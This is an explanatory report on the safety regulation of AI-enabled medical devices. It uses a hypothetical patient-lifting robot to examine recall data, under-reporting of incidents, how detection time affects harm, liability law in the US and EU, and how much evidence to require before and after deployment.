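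Even a proven rise in injuries per operation wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Surgeons might have begun using TruDi on harder cases, or Acclarent might have changed something else in the same release. A fair test would compare the old and new versions over the same months with similar surgeons and patients, and check whether the position on the screen matched the real one in each injury. TruDi may still be at fault, and a ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to demand the usage figures and logs, which the company is better able to supply than the patients are.

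Usage figures can help show whether a rise in incident reports reflects greater risk or more use. In a 2016 study, Homa Alemzadeh, Nancy Leveson and colleagues found 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA had received between 2000 and 2013, nearly all about the da Vinci. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments had fallen into patients in 14.7% of the reports, and in 7.3% the surgeons had switched to an operation without the robot. The yearly number of reports grew steeply, but so did the number of operations, and the rate of reported deaths and injuries had stayed fairly steady since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

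That rate is only a rough guide to the robot's safety. It leaves out unreported events and includes deaths that the operation might have caused without a robot. The robots of that period also didn't use machine learning to make decisions, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

### What the recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. About 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year. The study counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single problem could appear several times.

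According to the study, the 43% is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Part of the gap may arise because recently cleared devices haven't been in use long enough to have a late recall. But the study's survival analysis, which allows for this, gives a similar result. It estimates that about 8.2% of devices would have a recall within five years, with roughly 41% of that risk in the first year.

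Devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push for faster launches. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, so faults in their devices are found sooner. The study didn't adjust for how much each device was used, which also weakens the finding on validation.

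*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern with more uncertainty. It followed 903 devices, and manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The gap shrank after the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the gap between them.

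The most relevant result for robots is probably that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of standalone software. The link between physical devices and recalls held up better after the adjustments than the link between clinical studies and recalls. Still, most of the devices were for radiology, and a scanner with built-in AI is not much like a robot that lifts people.

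A recall doesn't always end the problem. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still open when Lee, Kramer and colleagues finished collecting data, and 20 had been open for more than three years. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a dangerous fault would look safer by its recall count than one that announced it.

### Missing and late reports

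In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals in 1990, but in 2016 the FDA announced that it had inspected 17 hospitals and found that some had not filed required reports of deaths or serious injuries. Some staff didn't know the reports were required. In 2013 Michol Cooper and colleagues compared news reports and court records with the FDA's data on robotic surgery, and found eight cases that were missing from the data or that companies had reported late or incorrectly.

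Manufacturers also miss reporting deadlines. In the BMJ in 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from late 2019 to 2022. Some 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took more than 180 days. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably reduce late reporting a lot by pursuing a few companies. The study couldn't count events that nobody reported.

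Ren and colleagues found no problem report in the FDA's database and no European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched devices by name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Manufacturers can also find faults through their own tests, without a complaint. Even so, an absence of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

Someone also has to read the reports and recognise a pattern. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A nurse who sees a patient fall may report only the fall, without knowing that a learned model decided when to lift the patient.

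### How many patients fall before anyone notices

With the hidden fault, the hospital's fleet causes 0.1 harmful falls a day. Suppose staff report 20% of them as possible robot failures (an invented figure, like the others). That gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 reports a day. On average, the first report comes after 50 days and 5 harmful falls, and the third after 150 days and 15 harmful falls.

These are averages, and actual results can vary widely by chance. There is a 37% chance of no report in the first 50 days and about a 13% chance that ten or more patients fall before the first report.

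Waiting for a third report gives much stronger evidence of a fault, but another 10 harmful falls occur on average between the first report and the third. One report is weak evidence, because a sound robot has about a 10% chance of producing at least one within 50 days, compared with 63% for a faulty robot. A sound robot would produce three reports within 150 days only about 0.4% of the time.

Legal deadlines add to the delay. A US hospital has 10 work days, or about two weeks, to tell the manufacturer about a serious injury, and the manufacturer then has 30 days to tell the FDA. If both took all the time allowed, the FDA would hear about the fall about 44 days later. By then the fleet would have caused about 4.4 more harmful falls, almost as many as it caused before the first report.

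If ten hospitals, rather than one, used the same faulty robot, the first report would come after 5 days instead of 50, but five patients would still have fallen by then, because staff report only one fall in five. To protect more patients, hospitals have to report a larger share of falls or count events that happen before anyone is hurt.

Automatic logging can do both. Suppose the robot recorded every sudden loss of support and staff checked each patient afterwards, so the log captured every harmful fall. Suppose also that a pressure mat recorded every lift that began before the patient's feet were flat. The calculation assumes the mat only records, because one that blocked the motor would prevent many of these falls. With the fault, these early lifts happen once in 100 stands, or once a day.

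| What the hospital counts | First signal | Harmful falls by then | Third signal | Harmful falls by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports of 20% of harmful falls | 50 days | 5 | 150 days | 15 |
| Logs of every harmful fall | 10 days | 1 | 30 days | 3 |
| Logs of every early lift | 1 day | 0.1 | 3 days | 0.3 |

Fault-free robots also lift early now and then, so the hospital needs a threshold for investigating. If it investigated whenever the mat recorded three early lifts in a five-day period, a faulty fleet would trigger an investigation in about 87% of periods and a fault-free fleet in about 1.4%, or roughly once a year. One false alarm a year seems acceptable in exchange for finding the fault within about a week instead of five months.

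The log would also count every stand and record the software version. The hospital could then calculate a rate for each version, which nobody can do from the public reports on TruDi.

Logs are also incomplete. A log won't show pain that begins the next day unless someone links it to the patient's record, and it won't help if nobody has the job of reading it. Hospitals also need to keep logs long enough. If staff reports took 150 days to reveal the fault, a hospital that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the records of about the first six falls. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

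## Settle who is responsible

After the 8.20 am fall on ward 4, people will ask who was responsible. They could mean who had to keep the robot safe, who has to explain what happened, or who has to pay for the patient's care. The answers may differ. Perhaps only the manufacturer can explain why the software classified a hidden foot as flat, while the hospital's insurer pays because the nurse on duty had no training. If a hospital settles only who pays, it may find after a fall that no one was responsible for preventing it.

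### Divide the duties

The table gives a suggested division of duties for the example robot. It includes a foundation model supplier because the robot might use another company's model to understand a patient who says "wait".

| Duty | Manufacturer | Model supplier | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Controls the hazards of the whole robot, including likely mistakes by staff | Discloses the model's known limits and test results | Examines the safety case; leaves the design alone | Reports design problems that appear on the ward |
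| Local fit | States which patients, rooms and staffing the tests covered | States which languages and kinds of speech it tested | Compares the ward with the intended use and can refuse the robot | Doesn't use the robot for patients outside its limits |
| Training | Teaches known failures as well as normal use | Explains the model's failures to the manufacturer | Checks competence and schedules trained staff | Lifts by hand if her credential has lapsed |
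| Updates | Tests and labels every version | Gives notice before changing the model | Retests each version and decides when to install it | Reports any change in how the robot behaves |
| Supervision | Makes sure safety doesn't depend on impossibly fast reactions | No duty on the ward | Provides enough staff, and the authority to stop | Checks the patient, stays within reach, stops the robot when there is time |
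| Reporting | Investigates, tells the regulator and warns other hospitals | Supplies records of the model's version and output | Preserves the logs, reports the fall and tells the patient | Writes down promptly what she saw |

The hospital should name a person for each duty in its column. The hospital usually has no contract with the model supplier, so the manufacturer has to get the supplier to commit to its duties. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing for Irish life science companies, advises them to establish who can change each safety-critical digital part, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. A company's contracts with developers should also give it the information it needs to investigate a safety problem.

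### Negligence, product liability and hospital liability

**Negligence** means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. In a case against a clinician, the court asks what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. A nurse who approved a lift while her back was to the patient would probably fall short of that standard.

A **product liability** claim requires the patient to show that a defect in the robot's construction, design or warnings injured her. Under strict liability, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, but many US states apply a test close to negligence when the complaint is about design or warnings.

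**Hospitals** are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so a patient harmed by a careless nurse need not sue the nurse. Hospitals can also be liable for their own failures, such as letting someone use a robot after too little training.

A patient can lose her case even when the robot has a fault, because she normally has to show that the fault more likely than not caused her injury. The example robot's hidden fault makes harmful falls ten times as common, so it causes nine in ten of them. A milder fault that raised the rate from 1 to 1.8 per 10,000 stands would cause 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 44% of the falls. It would injure about three people a year at this hospital, but none of them could win on the statistics alone. A log of the patient's own lift could show whether the fault caused her fall.

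### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008 Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. His surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had performed 80 to 100 such operations without a robot but two with the robot, both under supervision. Harrison let surgeons use the robot unsupervised after two operations, while one other hospital in the state required three and another required four. Experts later testified that surgeons become confident with the da Vinci only after 150 to 250 operations.

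Intuitive, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It told them to avoid patients who had had lower abdominal surgery or whose body mass index was 30 or more, and warned that operating without tilting the patient steeply head-down was unsafe. Taylor had undergone three such surgeries and his index was 39. Bildsten didn't tilt him steeply because of his weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectal wall tore. He needed a ventilator, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

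Taylor sued, and his widow continued the case. The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled before trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the judge had declined to tell the jurors that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

The state's Supreme Court ruled that this was an error. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the majority in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* that warning the doctor doesn't count as warning the hospital, which buys the robot and decides who may use it. A hospital can't set sensible training requirements if it doesn't know the risks. Owens compared the case to aviation, where an airline needs the aircraft's manual, just as its pilots do.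 The court also held that strict liability, rather than negligence, governs whether the warnings were adequate. It threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

The court did not find Intuitive liable. Because Bildsten had gone ahead despite specific warnings, it allowed a new jury to consider whether his negligence was a superseding cause, a later act that cuts off the manufacturer's liability. Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but dissented because she thought a patient's family couldn't sue over a duty owed to someone else.

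The ruling also interprets a Washington statute under which manufacturers must provide warnings "with the product", so courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called it a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. Med Device Online (2017) urged manufacturers to confine the ruling to its unusual facts, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier. All three took the manufacturers' side, but they are probably right that the decision has limited reach.

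But the majority's practical point holds in any state. If the example robot's maker knows that blankets hide patients' feet and tells only the nurses, it leaves out the people who write the ward's rules and buy its mats. A hospital outside Washington can require the same warnings by contract.

### How FDA review can block a lawsuit

Whether a US patient can sue the manufacturer may depend on how the FDA reviewed the robot. Under a rule called preemption, federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The US Supreme Court counts the duties that state courts enforce in injury suits as state requirements.

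In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval (PMA), and the Supreme Court ruled that this barred claims that Medtronic should have designed or labelled it differently. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims that a manufacturer broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law, for example by building a robot differently from its approved design.

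A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block such suits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker, the Court explained that the FDA had compared the device with an older one and had not set safety requirements specific to it. At the time, the agency spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) and 1,200 reviewing a PMA. The law on De Novo devices is less settled, because a manufacturer could argue that a patient's claim would impose requirements beyond the FDA's special controls.

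Preemption could shift lawsuits over autonomous robots toward the people with the least control over the software. If a robot needed a PMA because of its autonomy, approval would shield the manufacturer from many claims just as its software took over more of the work. Lawyers could still sue the hospital and the surgeon for negligence, and would have good reason to. A hospital that buys an approved robot should therefore press the manufacturer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the hospital's losses.

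### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave the date as 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 moved it by a day.)

Software now counts as a product. If a defective speech model made the example robot unsafe, the patient could claim from the model's supplier as well as the robot's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer had integrated the model or agreed to its integration. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a robot for its own use, and it can also count as one if it substantially modifies a robot without the original manufacturer's consent.

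A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its ability to keep learning and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, warnings can't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers should foresee that a user's concentration may lapse. A manual's warning about blankets would therefore be a weak defence.

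The directive also extends responsibility to updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A substantial update also counts as a new entry onto the market, so a robot sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after such an update. The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control.

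Patients should find it easier to get evidence. Once a patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. According to the recitals, this includes lacking a log that the law requires.
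- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the patient establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Matheson notes that the directive cites innovative medical devices as an example of such complexity. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

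The presumption about cause could help a patient whose robot had the milder fault. She would have to prove the defect, but because a fall is typical of a faulty lift, the court could then presume that the defect caused hers. The manufacturer could answer that 56% of the falls would have happened anyway. The courts would have to decide whether that is enough to rebut the presumption.

### National laws

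Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and the remaining twelve had published none. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence based on scientific knowledge, as the directive permits.

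Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as software suppliers, and appoint an expert to examine source code or training data before the other side sees it. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the directive's deadline, according to the parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Matheson reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

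Italy has gone further for AI by letting anyone harmed by an AI system claim directly against the liability insurer, under a decree in force since 30 September, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Britain has not yet changed its rules, but the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software and AI as products and expects to report late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

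### Blame on the nearest clinician

A nurse standing beside a robot is easier to blame than an engineer who chose its training data two years earlier. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person in it protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

This happened, at least partly, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of its drivers.

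Surgeons seem to expect the blame when surgery involving AI goes wrong. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a 2025 paper from the surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues report that surgeons in interview studies generally still saw themselves as the "captain of the ship". There is little legal precedent on surgical AI, but courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool. A surgeon who follows bad AI advice can be negligent if a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised the mistake. Ignoring the advice may not protect the surgeon either. In a survey of the public, clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient came to harm.

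The SAGES paper spreads responsibility across surgeons, developers and hospitals. Developers can be liable for biased data, poor validation or missing warnings, and hospitals for failing to vet the software, install updates or withdraw a system that performs badly. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with an injury that follows five successive failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon.

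They recommend certifying clinicians to use particular AI tools. A surgeon who lacked the certificate and didn't tell the patient could then be in breach of informed consent, even if she operated competently. Certification would help with known failures, but it can't prepare anyone for an undiscovered fault, and it could make it easier to argue that the user should have known better. Their proposal that developers build limits into the tools is stronger. A tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease, for example, should block assessments of people with ulcerative colitis, so that the clinician doesn't have to remember the restriction.

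Blame should depend on whether the person knew of the danger, or should have known, and whether she had the time and authority to prevent it. Bildsten knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate" and could have operated without the robot. A nurse on ward 4 can be held responsible for checking the patient's feet before she approves a lift, but not for failing to stop a fall that takes half a second.

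### When nobody answers

However, sharing responsibility can let the manufacturer blame the model supplier, the supplier blame the manufacturer's instructions, and the hospital point to the regulator's clearance. In the TruDi lawsuits, Acclarent says it only distributed the system. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody can fully predict or control them. That seems too pessimistic for hospital robots, because somebody chose to let learned software start a motor, even if nobody chose the particular error. Similarly, according to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

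The directive deals with the problem partly through joint liability, which lets the patient claim the full amount from any liable company. Suppose she is owed €300,000, with the manufacturer responsible for 70% and the model supplier for 30%. If the supplier goes bankrupt, she can still collect everything from the manufacturer, whereas she would lose €90,000 if each company owed only its own share. A nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the patient's own fault can. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative. If she can't identify any such company in the EU, the distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month.

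Compensation doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the robot. The hidden fault makes the hospital's fleet cause about 33 more harmful falls a year than it would without the fault. At an invented €200,000 each, those falls would cost €6.6 million. If only 20% led to successful claims, the manufacturer would pay about €1.3 million, so a €2 million fix would not pay for itself within the year. Logs that linked more of the falls to the fault would help more claims succeed, which would give the manufacturer a stronger financial reason to fix it.

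### One fall with poor records and with good ones

Suppose the nurse had checked both feet and approved the lift before the 8.20 am fall. Then suppose the patient drew her left foot back, a second before the motor started, under the blanket that caused both the camera and the mat to give wrong readings.

| | Poor records | Good records |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A sales brochure and a training certificate | A safety case that names the assumption that camera and mat fail independently, and who tested it |
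| Logs | Only the manufacturer has them | The hospital has copied the images, readings and software version |
| Contract | The hospital indemnifies the manufacturer for "user error" | The manufacturer covers losses from software and design faults |

If the records are poor, investigators have only the nurse's word and a screen that showed "ready". They conclude that the nurse missed the foot. The hospital pays the patient, can't recover anything from the manufacturer and retrains the nurse, while the same fault remains in robots at other hospitals. Under the EU directive, the patient could still sue the manufacturer and seek the logs, because a contract between two organisations can't take away the patient's rights. But the patient might not sue, and even in a lawsuit the logs might not emerge for years.

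With good records, the images clear the nurse within days. The manufacturer has to explain why nobody tested the mat under a blanket, and the hospital can recover what it has paid. Other hospitals learn about the fault before their patients fall.

Good logs can also be evidence against the nurse. If the blanket covered the foot all along and she approved the lift without looking, she made a mistake for which the hospital would probably be liable. The roster might show that she was covering two bays alone, which would be the hospital's own failure. The manufacturer could still be liable in the EU, because inattention is foreseeable and the mat was there to guard against it.

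Records from before the robot's introduction can hurt the hospital in the same way. Suppose its safety lead had written down that blankets covered the feet in 40% of stands, and nobody asked for a test. The patient's lawyer would use that note. But not looking carries legal risk too, because Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a hospital can be negligent for using AI that it hasn't properly checked. Without the note, the hospital would also have had less chance of preventing the fall.

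## Choose what to require before use and what to leave until after

The maker of the example robot could collect evidence for years and still have open questions about it. Regulators must decide for a whole country which questions the maker has to answer before the robot lifts a patient and which can wait, and each hospital must decide again for its own wards. They have to weigh the harm to patients from delaying a safe robot against the harm from launching an unsafe one.

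### The case for proof first

Some injuries are permanent, and people can be slow to notice what caused them. The history of surgical mesh shows how long this can take. In 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh product made for repairing pelvic organ prolapse. It warned of complications in 2008, ordered manufacturers to study their products in 2012, and stopped sales of the last products for repair through the vagina in 2019, because the manufacturers had not shown that these products were safe and effective enough. Tissue grows into mesh, so surgeons often can't remove all of it from women who were harmed before the risks were understood.

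Patients on an ordinary ward also haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. In a trial, they would hear about the risks and could decline, but on the ward they get whatever robot the hospital bought. If the hospital is still finding out whether that robot drops people, it is using them as research subjects without their consent.

Regulators and hospitals also lose bargaining power once a robot is in use. The manufacturer has to show that the robot is safe before launch, but afterwards someone else usually has to show that it is dangerous, often with data that the manufacturer holds. Staff come to depend on the technology too. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026), a report from the European Congress of Radiology, describes a hospital in southwest London that lost its chest X-ray software in 2025 because funding ran out. Some radiologists and trainees found they could no longer report X-rays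 confidently without it.

### The case for earlier use with monitoring

Trials are too small to find rare failures. By the rule of three, a trial would need 30,000 stands without a harmful fall to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would perform that many in a month of ordinary use.

Delay also withholds the benefit. A sound robot prevents 0.01 harmful falls a day at one hospital, so at 500 such hospitals it would prevent five a day. Nobody reports the falls that a delayed robot would have prevented, so regulators probably feel less pressure over them than over a robot that drops someone.

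Real wards also differ from test sites. The London software was meant to speed up cancer diagnosis by flagging suspicious X-rays. The share of patients who had a CT scan within the national target time rose from about 20% to nearly 50%, and the average wait fell from about six days to three and a half. Other changes at the hospital might explain some of the improvement. But radiographers also had to explain worrying findings to patients and arrange urgent scans, and no test of the software's accuracy would have revealed this extra work.

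Kicky van Leeuwen, a speaker at the same session, argued that the real work begins after deployment. She said that hospitals' tests before launch often measure how well the software performs rather than what happens to patients, and that scanners, software and patient populations keep changing. She favoured continuous monitoring, with closer scrutiny where the clinical risk is higher. But she was talking about software that interprets images, and her argument is weaker for a machine that lifts people.

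### The FDA's question and the replies

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. Mondaq (2026) explains that tests before sale would probably miss some of such a device's behavior, because its outputs vary and the manufacturer or model supplier may change it later. According to Innolitics, the suggested monitoring consists of repeating the premarket benchmarks, asking independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs, and watching for gradual changes in performance. A lifting robot would also need logs of forces, early lifts and falls.

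Innolitics has argued since 2024 for requiring less study before use in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It says a premarket study covers one version of the software and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. The firm's customers would save money under this approach, but it is right that a study covers only one version. However, monitoring catches failures only after they happen. That may be acceptable when the failure is a badly worded summary that a doctor will read, but it is much less acceptable when the failure breaks a patient's hip.

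Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance on PMA and De Novo reviews already let manufacturers use data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. The focus on effectiveness matters because a hospital could reasonably find out after launch whether the example robot reduces nurses' back injuries, but it needs a good idea beforehand of how often the robot drops patients.

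By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The main groups had also disagreed in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new monitoring duties and wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models might not need monitoring at all. That seems wrong for the example robot, because its locked software could have a hidden fault from the first day or start making more mistakes when winter blankets arrive.

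Hospitals and surgeons wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association took this position in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, and added that some rural hospitals lack the staff to do the monitoring. Patients asked to be told how AI is involved in their care and when a model changes.

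If the FDA relaxed its premarket demands and the trade groups also won the argument over monitoring, patients would have less protection both before and after launch. The FDA's August paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, but Kayla Cristales, a lawyer whom MedTech Dive interviewed, thinks the agency may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates. Until the FDA settles its policy, hospitals will have to decide for themselves what to require before use and what to leave until after.

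### The example robot's first year

Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the example robot is sound and a 20% chance that it has the hidden fault. The hospital wants to minimise the expected number of harmful falls over the first year. If staff kept lifting every patient by hand, it would expect 7.3 harmful falls in that year.

With an **immediate launch**, a sound robot causes 3.65 harmful falls in the year. A faulty one causes 0.1 a day until staff withdraw it after *d* days, and manual care then causes 0.02 a day. The faulty robot's total for the year, including manual care, is 0.1*d* + 0.02 × (365 − *d*) = 7.3 + 0.08*d*. The expected total is 0.8 × 3.65 + 0.2 × (7.3 + 0.08*d*) = 4.38 + 0.016*d*.

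Under a **six-month delay**, other sites test the robot before launch. Assume the tests injure no one and always show whether the robot is faulty. Manual care causes 3.65 harmful falls in the first half of the year. In the second half, there are 1.825 if the robot is sound and 3.65 if it is faulty, because staff never use it. The total is 3.65 + 0.8 × 1.825 + 0.2 × 3.65 = 5.84. Launching at once is better only if 4.38 + 0.016*d* is less than 5.84, so staff would have to withdraw a faulty robot within about 91 days.

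If a 30-day trial screened as well as the longer one, manual care would cause 0.6 harmful falls during the trial. The remaining 335 days would add 0.8 × 3.35 + 0.2 × 6.7 = 4.02, for a total of 4.62. Launching at once would then be better only if staff withdrew a faulty robot within 15 days.

So the hospital has a much better alternative to an immediate launch than a six-month wait. Most of the harm from requiring proof comes from how long it delays use. Manufacturers and regulators can often shorten that delay without testing less, for example by testing at several sites at once.

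The next table uses the average detection times worked out earlier for the hidden fault.

| Staff withdraw the robot after | *d* | Expected falls if launched at once | Better than a six-month wait (5.84)? | Better than a 30-day trial (4.62)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third staff report | 150 days | 6.78 | No | No |
| The first staff report | 50 days | 5.18 | Yes | No |
| The first logged fall | 10 days | 4.54 | Yes | Yes |
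| The third logged early lift | 3 days | 4.43 | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows make the immediate launch look better than it is because they ignore false alarms. A sound fleet has a harmful fall about every 100 days of use. If staff stopped the robots for two weeks to investigate each one, the stoppages would add about 0.45 falls a year, or 0.36 after allowing for the 80% chance that the robot is sound. That raises the third row from 4.54 to 4.90, which is worse than the trial. If staff investigated after three early lifts within five days, they would find the fault in about six days, with roughly one false alarm a year. The total would be about 4.58, almost the same as for the trial.

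### Imperfect tests and other assumptions

No real trial screens perfectly. Let *p* be the chance of a fault, *s* the share of faulty robots that the trial catches and *T* the length of the delay in days. Let *h* be the extra harmful falls a day from a faulty robot (0.08) and *b* the falls a day that a sound one prevents (0.01). If the trial never rejects a sound robot, launching at once is better when

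*p* × *s* × *h* × *d* < (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*

The left side is the harm the trial would prevent, and the right side is the benefit patients lose by waiting. With the original figures and perfect screening, this reduces to *d* < *T* ÷ 2. If the trial catches only half of the faulty robots, perhaps because it runs in summer and the fault appears under winter blankets, the break-even point doubles to about 182 days for the six-month wait and 30 days for the trial.

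A trial can also reject a sound robot. Suppose the 30-day trial consists of 3,000 stands in a harness, and the robot passes only if the harness never catches anyone. A sound robot fails 26% of the time and a faulty one passes 5% of the time. If the hospital never uses a robot that fails, the expected total of harmful falls is 5.31 + 0.0008*d*, and the break-even rises from 15 days to about 61. If the trial allows one catch, a sound robot fails only 4% of the time, but a faulty one passes 20% of the time. The expected total is then 4.72 + 0.0032*d*, and the break-even is about 26 days. If staff take 50 days to withdraw a faulty robot, the stricter test leads to more expected harmful falls than the more lenient one, 5.35 compared with 4.88.

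Better measurement would help more than either pass mark. In 3,000 stands, a pressure mat would record about 3 early lifts by a sound robot and 30 by a faulty one. With a limit of 12 early lifts, the trial would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a sound robot, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a faulty one, provided the fault causes early lifts.

The answer depends heavily on how likely a fault is. This table returns to perfect screening.

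| Chance of a fault | Break-even against a six-month wait | Break-even against a 30-day trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than a year | 71 days |
| 10% | 205 days | 34 days |
| 20% | 91 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 23 days | 4 days |

A manufacturer that believes its robot is 95% likely to be sound can therefore favour an early launch in good faith, while a hospital that starts from 50% can oppose it in equally good faith. They could argue at length about principles without noticing that they disagree about this probability. Bench tests, shadow mode and the full list of earlier trials can help settle the disagreement.

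If falls caused by a faulty robot lead to injuries twice as severe as those from other falls, each should count as two. The extra harm per day then rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and the break-even points fall from 91 days to about 41 and from 15 days to about 7.

### A rule for dividing the evidence

Regulators and hospitals should require more evidence before use as the possible injury becomes more severe and harder to reverse, and as faults take longer to detect. They can require less if patients lose a lot by waiting. The two-axis scheme in the FDA's paper covers severity and independence of action but leaves out detection time, which matters just as much.

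Using a sound robot in 100 hospitals brings 100 times the benefit of using it in one, so the break-even in days stays the same. But one trial can serve all 100 hospitals, which makes an expensive trial easier to justify. Starting small also makes sense, because if staff took six days to withdraw a faulty robot, 100 hospitals would have about 60 harmful falls, while a single hospital would probably have none or one.

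These demands should rise gradually. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, says in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that abrupt cut-offs would encourage manufacturers to design around category boundaries instead of risks. The Chamber represents device makers, but the example robot supports its point, because a manufacturer in the EU may avoid outside review by calling the robot a hoist.

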